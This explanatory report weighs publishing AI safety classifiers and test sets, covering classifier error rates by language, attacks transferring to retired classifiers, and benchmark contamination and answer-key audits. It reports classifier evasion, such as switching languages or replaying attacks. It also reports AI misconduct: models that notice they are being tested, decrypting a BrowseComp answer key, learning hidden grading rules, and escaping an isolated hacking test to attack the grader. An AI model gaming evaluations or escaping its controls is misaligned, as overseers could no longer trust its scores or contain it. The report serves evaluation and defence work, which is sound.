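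Meta has since released a second version, which does not help products that still use the first. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Prompt Guard 2*, Meta dropped the separate category for injections and concentrated on explicit attacks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split up long prompts because the model can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Attackers can read this advice too, but without it developers might leave part of each long prompt unchecked.

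### Why makers publish classifiers anyway

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 and said it wanted feedback from safety researchers. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that "safety tools should be available for all to study, modify and reuse", as quoted in ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, counts it as an advantage that nobody can ever withdraw the model. This does benefit people who depend on the model, but it also makes any flaws in the released copies permanent.

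Unlike most classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard reads both the message and a policy that the customer supplies. A games forum, for example, could supply a policy for finding posts about cheating. An attacker who downloads the weights still doesn't know a customer's policy, unless the customer uses a public one, such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

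OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists the company's internal classifier separately from the public models, although ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a model that OpenAI uses in its own products. The internal classifier applied several policies correctly to 52.2% of test items, compared with 46.3% for the larger public model. OpenAI seems to have released a model closely related to its own classifier and kept the original private. This gives other companies a useful tool without giving attackers an exact copy of OpenAI's defences, though attacks that work on the public model may also work on the internal one.

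Meta released Llama Guard 4, which checks text and images, on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025). In the model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities so that it can improve future versions. Meta also claims there that the model roughly matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English but only 43% in seven other languages.

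Llama Guard 4 and its predecessor are both public, so other developers could check Meta's comparison of them. Qwen found that Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 on English prompts, against 79.4 for its predecessor. The score combines harmful messages caught with false alarms, and 100 is perfect. For replies in many languages, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports 53.4 for Llama Guard 4 and 65.8 for the older version. Qwen makes a competing product, and public benchmarks define harm differently from Meta, so these results don't prove that Meta's were wrong. They still give customers a reason to test both versions before upgrading.

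### What outsiders found in open classifiers

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also tested classifiers built for chatbots, using hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Some messages were harmless but looked hateful, such as replies that quoted an insult in order to criticise it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives results for four of the languages:

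| Language | Harmless messages flagged, Qwen3Guard (8B) | Harmless messages flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful messages missed, Qwen3Guard (8B) | Hateful messages missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 65% | 16% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 69% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 57% | 77% | 40% |

The largest version of Qwen3Guard, 8B, was much better than the smallest at telling hateful messages from non-hateful ones in nine languages, but hardly any better in Arabic or Hindi. These classifiers are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate-speech tests may understate how well they do that. Still, Arabic speakers who rely on one would want to know about a gap this large. Attackers could also use the finding by switching languages.

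Classifiers may also treat groups of people differently. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three classifiers on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, counting sentences it labelled "controversial". These rates are high partly because simpler filters had already flagged every sentence in the comparison.

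Human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the classifiers flagged. The rate of wrongful flags on ordinary text could be quite different, because there were only two annotators, both students, and the sample of 500 sentences deliberately included many on which the automated systems disagreed.

Dialect can have a similar effect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators and found that one blocked harmless prompts at a rate 28 percentage points higher when they were written in Chicano English. Random typing errors did not explain the gap, and the effect was close to zero for Indian English.

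### Publishing only the categories

Some companies describe what a hosted classifier should block and keep the rest private. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging, with examples of each. It says its safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk requests. It doesn't give the exact fraction, so a security firm can't tell from the description how often the classifier will block its staff's requests.

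A list like this gives attackers little they could not guess, and it lets customers recognise a wrongful block. It helps auditors much less, because they still have to send their test messages to the live service, where thousands of suspicious requests look like an attack. The company may also change the classifier at any time, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, so an audit can soon be out of date.

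Publishing a classifier's method can help outsiders even without the weights. Anthropic never released its classifiers' weights, but it described how a model writes their training examples from a detailed policy, and Astroware's HaloGuard imitates that approach. The smaller version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of European and Semitic languages. Astroware attributes the higher rates to limited training data in the Indian and Southeast Asian languages. Outsiders now know to ask whether Anthropic's classifiers have the same problem.

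A company could publish error rates for each language without releasing the classifier's weights, but it would need enough test messages to tell real differences from chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that if the true error rate were 10% in all of ten languages, testing 100 messages in each would produce a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst language by chance alone. About 200 messages per language would usually be enough to detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest.

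### Is a retired version safe to publish?

Suppose a company replaces its hosted classifier and considers publishing the old one. Auditors could then find out which harmless messages it used to block, but attackers could also test attacks on it in private and try the successful ones on the new version.

The closest measurement concerns attacks on chatbots. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to collect attacks on four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight models, and then tried each collection on the other generations. About 34% of the attacks collected on Gemma 3 got a harmful answer from Gemma 3 itself, but only 2.4% got one from Gemma 4. No collection succeeded more than 7.9% of the time on another generation.

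This may be too encouraging for classifiers. An attack on a classifier only has to get past it, while an attack on a chatbot must also produce a harmful answer. When Mitra counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, 14% to 18% of replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 4, and 44% to 46% on Gemma 3. The Gemma generations also differ in size and design, probably more than a classifier differs from its next routine update. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on earlier Grok models often worked on later ones with little change, but does not measure how often.

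Attacks designed for one classifier seem to work poorly on classifiers built on different base models. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) altered safe images so that a classifier would flag them as unsafe. This worked 76% to 86% of the time on the classifier used to make the images, but at most 3.7% of the time on others, which process images differently. A new classifier built on the same base model as its retired predecessor would probably share more of the predecessor's weaknesses.

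A replacement can keep old faults, as happened with NeuralHash. Apple changed the version on Macs around the end of 2023 without announcing it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated their tests on the new version and found fewer collisions between ordinary faces but more between blurred ones. Their method of finding collisions still worked, but they were looking for new ones, so the results don't show whether the old pairs still matched.

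Making a classifier harder to fool could make it more useful to attackers once it is retired and published. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers and found that attacks designed on the hardened ones worked better against other models. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for text classifiers.

A small transfer rate can still be dangerous. Suppose a company bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, and 3% of attacks that beat the old classifier also beat the new one. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who has the old classifier has a 46% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97²⁰). If one in 1,000 attempts works for an attacker who doesn't have it, that attacker's chance is only 2%. These numbers are invented, but the company should make the same comparison before publishing, between the success rates of attacks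 developed with and without access to the old classifier.

The company can run this test itself, since it has both versions. It should let the test's attackers adapt their attacks slightly, as real attackers would. It should also check that no customers still use the old version before treating it as retired.

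## How long does a published test set stay useful?

A published test set can show signs of becoming less useful within six months, yet some sets that have been public for years seem little affected. How long one lasts depends largely on what developers put into their training data, which the test's authors cannot control. Delaying publication helps with a jailbreak because it becomes less dangerous once the developer fixes the weakness, but a model can memorise test questions just as easily a year later. The authors can publish their questions safely only once they have stopped relying on the scores.

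### How a test loses its value

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model and spoil a test such as the hospital group's 200 questions about drug doses:

| Type | How it might happen to the hospital's test | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | A developer's web crawler collects the questions and answers | Keeping the questions secret |
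| **Derivative** | The pharmacists based the questions on an online dosing guide, which the model has read | Questions that combine several sources |
| **Temporal** | A question asks which drug will do better in a trial, and the training data includes the result | Asking only about events after training ended |
| **Distributional** | The developer trains the model on thousands of similar questions | Changing the names and numbers to see if the score falls |
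| **Acquired** | The chatbot finds the answers on the web during the test | Cutting off the internet and checking the logs |

Secrecy prevents only the direct type. The others don't always matter, because prior knowledge spoils a test only if it lets the model score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. If the hospital wants a chatbot that knows the standard doses, it is good that the model has read the guide. But if the chatbot must work out doses for unusual patients, a model that only remembers the guide's examples will look better than it is.

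Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions. They might write similar examples, train the model on the answer format or guess what the marker rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own questions enter the training data. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, which is a particular worry for safety tests.

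### Measuring contamination

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test of the same kind. Suppose chatbot A answers 90% of a hospital's 200 published questions correctly. The same pharmacists write 200 new ones, and A gets 78% of those right. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be from 5 to 19 points. The new questions might also be harder, so the hospital gives both sets to chatbot B, whose developer finished training it before the hospital published anything. B scores 80% on the old questions and 79% on the new ones, so the two sets are about equally hard. A scored ten points higher than B on the published questions, but no higher on the new ones.

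A model can memorise much of a published test set and raise its score only modestly. If a model would answer 78% of the questions correctly without memorisation, and always gets memorised questions right, it must have memorised about 55% of them to score 90% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.78 ≈ 0.90). Memorisation also adds less to the score as models improve. A model that could answer 95% of the questions unaided would gain at most five points from memorising them all.

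GSM1k is a well-known early example of a fresh test, modelled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites GSM1k as evidence that several models were overfitted to the original problems.

A second method compares a model's scores on material from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. White and colleagues report that models did much worse on programming-contest problems that appeared after their cutoffs. For earlier problems, a model's success was closely related to how often the problem appeared on GitHub. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models answering forecasting questions were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate about events settled before their cutoffs. The gap between hosted and locally run models fell from 35.8% to 8.9% when the researchers used only uncontaminated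 questions.

Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff has become harder because cutoffs are now so recent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that the cutoffs of some leading models fall in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of clean tasks. *SGAnalog* (2026), a test of circuit design, has no tasks from after Claude Opus 5's cutoff. It warns that older and newer tasks may differ in difficulty, so a gap in scores between them does not by itself measure contamination.

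A model's stated training cutoff may not show how recent its training data is. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the cutoff usually describes the first and largest stage of training, and that developers may use newer data in later stages. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, was trained on data up to September 2025 in the first stage and up to May 2026 in the later one. Several Chinese developers give no cutoff in the documents that *Beyond Passing Tests* examined. Test material may also be older than its publication date suggests. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses only biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, and dropped 95 candidates because earlier drafts were already online.

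The third method tests whether a model can reproduce test questions that are not in its prompt. Long exact matches are strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Failure to reproduce a question is much weaker evidence that it was absent, since the model may have learned the answer without the wording, or may reproduce the question only when prompted differently.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

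In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and has to fix the code. Developers used it widely to compare models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would no longer report scores on the set.

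One reason was that many tasks had faulty tests. The other was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task's wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identification code. OpenAI published its most striking examples but not the share of tasks affected, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a broader measure, in which models given only the text of a bug report could name the faulty file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with up to 53% of tasks from other projects.

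Delaying the test's publication would have done little to prevent this. The bug reports and fixes were already public when researchers turned them into a test, and developers commonly train on open-source code. In one case, GPT-5.2 worked out what a hidden test required by recalling the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination, but later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Another replacement, DeepSWE, came out in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 had the top score on DeepSWE, at 70%, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, compared with 39% on SWE-Bench Pro.

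*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, solved 83.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Its score fell to 68.0% on modified versions from another benchmark, MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. But if much of it came from familiarity with the originals, DeepSWE had begun to lose its value within about six months.

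The same researchers found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned hidden marking rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, another test for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the ranges of all four voices, which the hidden tests check but the task description omits. When simply doing the tasks, it mentioned such rules in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and the model could have guessed some of the rules. Schaeffer and Räuker reported earlier that when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model still followed the rule, which guessing is less likely to explain.

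### The same public questions in four models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four *base models*, which are models that have been through only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with any answer options and the reference answer. The table shows the share of questions leaked for six of the 20 test sets:

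| Test set | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

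Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced four HumanEval problems in a row, including a typing error. All four developers could have downloaded the same files, but two of the models leaked fewer than one HumanEval problem in ten. A developer that filters its training data carefully can apparently keep out most of a well-known test. However, a test's publisher cannot make every developer do this, and one careless developer is enough to make a ranking misleading.

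ERNIE had the highest average score of the four, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, and the lower figure is a poor measure of how well it can program. A new parallel test would give a better estimate of its ability.

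Most test authors take few precautions against their tests losing value over time. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated 26 well-known benchmarks on several qualities, including this kind of protection, which they call *longevity*. They listed ways a test could go wrong, gave each a severity, and awarded points for precautions. For instance, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, restricts this. McGregor and colleagues judged that the restriction makes the problem 70% less likely, so AILuminate earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, earns no points for this problem.

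Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less out of 100 for longevity. AILuminate scored highest, at 75, but some of the people responsible for the ratings had also helped write it. The scores measure precautions rather than actual damage. For example, HellaSwag scored only 5, but none of the four base models reproduced any of it.

McGregor and colleagues think the low scores reflect the authors' aims more than bad design. Most of the authors were academics, whose field expects them to publish data so that others can repeat the work. A researcher trying to improve a model also learns more from a test when the individual questions are available. But the hospital has to choose a chatbot, and a score that comes from memorized answers will mislead it.

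### Do models refuse published prompts more readily?

A safety test often consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. If developers train a model to refuse those exact requests, it will look safer than it is. This can happen by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a collection of examples for training models to refuse more sensitively, contained 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a published refusal test, because both had drawn on the same public data. The team found and removed the 37 before testing, but a less careful team might not have checked.

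The largest reported gap is for safety classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. One version of Qwen3Guard was 91.0% accurate on the published prompts but 33.8% accurate on the new ones, while Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. However, the published prompts were openly harmful and the new ones hid their purpose better, so Qwen3Guard might have done just as badly on well-disguised prompts even if no test set had been published.

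Other results suggest that models react to how a familiar test looks. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that models refuse the prompts in public safety sets largely because of conspicuous wording that real attackers would be unlikely to use. In the MLCommons jailbreak test, Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the same requests made plainly. Those models may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. They may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the automatic judge may have misgraded the replies.

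Published tests might also exaggerate how well models avoid refusing harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models on fixed tests of this ability and again on newly generated prompts. The average model moved 2.65 places between rankings, and one moved seven. Contamination may not be the cause, because results on one of the fixed tests had almost no relation to results on the new prompts, which suggests that the two measured different things.

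None of these studies compared published prompts with secret ones written to the same standard, so the effect of publication on safety scores is still unknown. As with spam rules, researchers could measure it by publishing a random half of a new set and checking whether later models refuse the published prompts more often than the secret ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves in an invented situation, such as a company where it could get away with deceiving its employer. The results mean little if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Researchers call this suspicion *evaluation awareness*.

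*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. The researchers trained a simple program to identify test prompts from a model's internal numbers. Given a random test prompt and a random ordinary one, the program picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it. Still, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models are better at recognising tests.

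A model that has read a hundred published scenarios about deceiving an employer may well recognise the next one as a test, but none of these studies shows that publication causes this. Models can also recognise a secret scenario because it is artificial or sets a task that nobody would yet entrust to an AI. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some of this awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. If models can tell from the situation itself that they are being tested, an embargo on the scenarios will not help much. Researchers could test whether publication matters by comparing how often models recognise published scenarios and closely matched secret ones.

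### Defences, and how they fail

A *canary string* can help trace a leaked copy, as in *EA-Graph*, but it more often marks a file that developers should keep out of training. Authors put the same long, unusual string in every file, and developers search their data for it and delete whatever contains it. *SGAnalog*, for example, puts a widely used canary in every circuit file it releases. The method works only if developers filter for the string, and it fails when somebody copies the questions into a blog post without the string. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that authors password-protect test files.

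Many authors encrypt their files and publish the password beside them. Web crawlers then collect only scrambled text, while researchers can decrypt the questions in a few seconds. It is no longer safe to assume that the machines collecting the data won't use the password, because AI agents can now browse the web and run programs. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic's model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the answers.

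In a corrected safety report, Anthropic listed 11 BrowseComp problems that a group of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The more important lesson is that encrypted answer keys are vulnerable, since a more determined agent could look up every answer. No training cutoff protects against this, because the model finds the answers during the test.

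Testers can cut off internet access, but a very capable model may get around this. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was running the test with some safeguards deliberately relaxed. It first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they had been attacking the program that marked the answers.

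Gated downloads keep out crawlers but rely on everyone with a copy to keep it private. A stricter option is to let nobody download the questions until a formal release. Financial Touchstone, a test about companies' annual reports, was withheld this way from late 2025. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used the unreleased questions to compare 20 models from ten providers, and also compared models with different cutoffs in case something had leaked. Once the questions are public, the same comparison on later models will be less reliable.

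The last defence is to generate new questions continually. The hospital could write a program that changes the patient's weight, age and medicines each time, so memorised answers would be wrong. But a model can learn the pattern instead of the answers, and a developer can use a public program to produce unlimited practice material. Angulo and colleagues advise testers to choose the changes in advance and report scores on both the original and altered questions.

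### Tests that are partly secret

AILuminate combines several of these defences. MLCommons paid suppliers to write new prompts, then drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Anybody can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it to grade models. It also has reserve prompts that it can swap in to check whether developers have fitted their models to the official ones.

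MLCommons keeps its grader secret too. The grader is a group of models that judge whether each reply is safe. A developer with a copy could run it on its chatbot's replies, block any marked unsafe, and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

The random draw makes the public practice prompts useful for measuring contamination. They should be about as hard as the official ones, so if a model does much better on them, its developer has probably trained on them. This comparison is nearly the experiment that the other safety studies lack. However, MLCommons must send its secret prompts to a developer's servers to test a hosted model, and the developer could record them. MLCommons relies partly on rules against tuning a model to the test, which it checks through technical measures and developers' declarations. It can ban a model permanently.

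AILuminate has no date for releasing its official prompts, whereas LiveBench keeps new questions secret only briefly. LiveBench covers mathematics, programming, reasoning and other skills, and takes many of its questions from recent contests, papers and news articles. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of its roughly 1,000 questions each month and to withhold the new ones for one month. The whole test would change roughly every six months, and about a sixth of it would always be secret. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, still described the same monthly replacement in May 2026.

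On this schedule, a typical question stays in use for about five months after its release. *BioStudyBench*, published in October 2026, tested Claude Opus 5.5, which has a stated cutoff of June. The delay between that model's cutoff and its release was therefore about four months at most, so it could have trained on LiveBench questions that were still in use. The schedule would be safe if the delay were six months, as one participant in the debate about software embargoes estimated. LiveBench could withhold questions for longer, but outsiders would have less time to inspect them while they were in use. It could also retire questions sooner, but the maintainers would have to write more of them, and they had already limited themselves to about 50 models and 200 new questions a month to keep the work manageable.

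ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has separate public and private versions. McGregor and colleagues gave the private version 52 for longevity and the public one 9. Competitions have used the private puzzles since 2019, and until mid-2024 the best scores on them rose more slowly than scores on the six other tests that McGregor and colleagues compared. Seven tests are too few to show that secrecy made the difference, and progress may instead have been slower because the puzzles were harder for language models. Models have since largely mastered the original ARC puzzles. Secrecy can't stop models from mastering a test, but once a test is too easy, its authors lose little by publishing it.

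The hospital could also publish its questions in stages. It might write 600 at the start, divide them at random into three batches, use one batch a year, and publish each batch when it retires. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in the old questions and check the scores the hospital relied on. The hospital could also test each new chatbot on both the published batch and the current secret one. Because the batches are random, a much higher score on the published batch would suggest contamination.

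## What goes unnoticed while a test set is secret?

Test authors make mistakes, and a secret test has few readers who might notice them. Auditors found errors in about 6% of the questions in one well-known public test and in 42% of the problems in a secret one. But publication doesn't guarantee quick corrections. The public test had been out for almost four years before that audit. Developers can also give private auditors access, but in 2026 they still controlled much of what those auditors could see and publish.

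### What readers found in public tests

If the answer key to the hospital group's 200 questions has ten wrong answers, a chatbot that gives every dose correctly scores 95%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. The errors also matter more as chatbots improve. They can account for at most ten of the 100 failures of a chatbot that scores 50%, but for up to half of the 20 failures of one that scores 90%.

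MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020 and became a standard way to compare language models. Researchers later rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand, using the original sources where they could find them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or unclear wording. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors.

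*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) published 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for the models of the time. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search scientific literature, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed mistakes in the answer key. It then had experts check the answers and the question writers' explanations against published research. The experts found directly conflicting evidence for 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. For example, one question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer in the key was oganesson, an artificial element that lasts for milliseconds and may not be a gas.

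FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam on the incentives for question writers, who had to write questions that leading models would get wrong. A question with a wrong answer in the key meets this requirement because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

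The exam's makers responded by checking a health-focused group of questions themselves. They put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as wrong. A later audit of the whole exam verified 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version.

When a program marks the answers, auditors need the program's code as well as the questions. KernelBench tests whether models can write code for graphics chips. Its marking program didn't test that code on enough unusual inputs, so it overstated how well models did by about 31%. OSWorld tests whether models can carry out tasks on a computer. Some of the websites it uses changed after its release, and its marking program began rejecting correct results. This error, which no review before release could have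 caught, understated performance on the web-browser tasks by 28%.

The same applies to the automatic judges in safety tests. Huang and colleagues ran one judge themselves and found that it counted far too many jailbreaks as successes. Outsiders can't check AILuminate's grader this way because it is secret.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funding

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders have to trust what it tells them about the problems and who has seen them.

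Epoch AI's paper on its FrontierMath benchmark did not at first disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI added this on 20 December 2024, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2%. OpenAI's contract had not allowed Epoch AI to disclose it earlier. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50.

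OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems. Critics replied that OpenAI could benefit from the problems in other ways, for instance by using them to choose between methods. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did so. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test of o3 and got different results in its own. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems, but outsiders cannot rerun either test to check.

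This problem had little to do with keeping the questions secret. If the contract had allowed it, Epoch AI could have named its funder on the first day without revealing any of them.

### FrontierMath's errors

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In January 2026 it corrected the marking program for one of the 48 secret problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, and the wording of another. Two versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have both problems right. Two problems are worth about four percentage points, which is a lot on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored only 19%.

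In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and a revised set came out on 12 June. The revision corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

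The early estimate was far too low. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 30 should have contained about 13 faulty ones. The first reviewers must have missed most of the errors or defined errors more narrowly.

### Did secrecy delay the corrections?

Epoch AI found FrontierMath's errors itself, whereas outsiders found those in the two public tests:

| Test | Who could read it | Who carried out the first large audit | Time from release to first results |
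|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | Anyone | Outside researchers | Nearly 4 years |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | Anyone | FutureHouse | 6 months |
| **FrontierMath** | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | Epoch AI, with AI help | 18 months |

Three tests are too few to isolate the effect of secrecy. Few people can check a research-level mathematics problem, and an AI-assisted review would probably have failed in 2024, when the best model solved 2% of these problems. One of FrontierMath's few *public* problems also had an error, which Epoch AI fixed only in January 2026, about 11 months after the date on the public set. Several models had been correctly solving the problem as worded, but the wording did not match the answer key.

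Still, secrecy probably caused some of the delay. FutureHouse didn't help write Humanity's Last Exam and could check it without permission. If the exam had been secret, FutureHouse would have received a low score and couldn't have told whether its agents or the answer key were wrong. OpenAI could read most of FrontierMath and had a reason to want the answer key corrected, since errors could lower its scores. Epoch AI's notes on the corrections don't mention any reports from OpenAI, so showing a test to one interested company is a poor substitute for letting anyone read it.

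### New York's law on used exams

School exams offer the closest precedent for a test that is secret before use and public afterwards. In 1979, after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, New York passed a "truth-in-testing" law for university admissions exams. According to Education Week (1990), the law let students obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct answers, and required testing companies to give the state their studies of whether the exams were valid and fair. New York State's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023) requires a company to file the questions, the acceptable answers and the rules for converting raw marks into final scores within 30 days of releasing the results.

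Students soon found mistakes. In October 1980 a question on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT admissions exam, asked how many faces would show if someone glued together two pyramids, one with five faces and one with four. The answer key gave seven, since gluing hides two of the nine. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, had answered five. He was right, because two pairs of neighbouring faces each line up to form a single flat surface. The testing company raised about 240,000 scores. New York's law did not apply in Florida, but the companies had begun to release some exams more widely.

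In May 1982 an SAT question asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around a circle three times as wide. The answer is four, which was not among the options. Three students complained, and the testing company rescored about 300,000 exams. The news broke within a month of the exam, so the students may have worked from memory rather than a published copy. An AI model that takes a secret test won't normally report a faulty question.

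Publishing the questions doesn't expose every fault. In *Testimony of Robert Schaeffer Before the New York Senate Higher Education Committee*, Schaeffer praised the law on behalf of FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. But he was speaking after a later failure in SAT scoring, and he complained that the industry still had no enforceable standards for quality control. Students can find a wrong answer in a published key, but they can't tell that a machine has misread their answers unless they see their own marked answer sheets.

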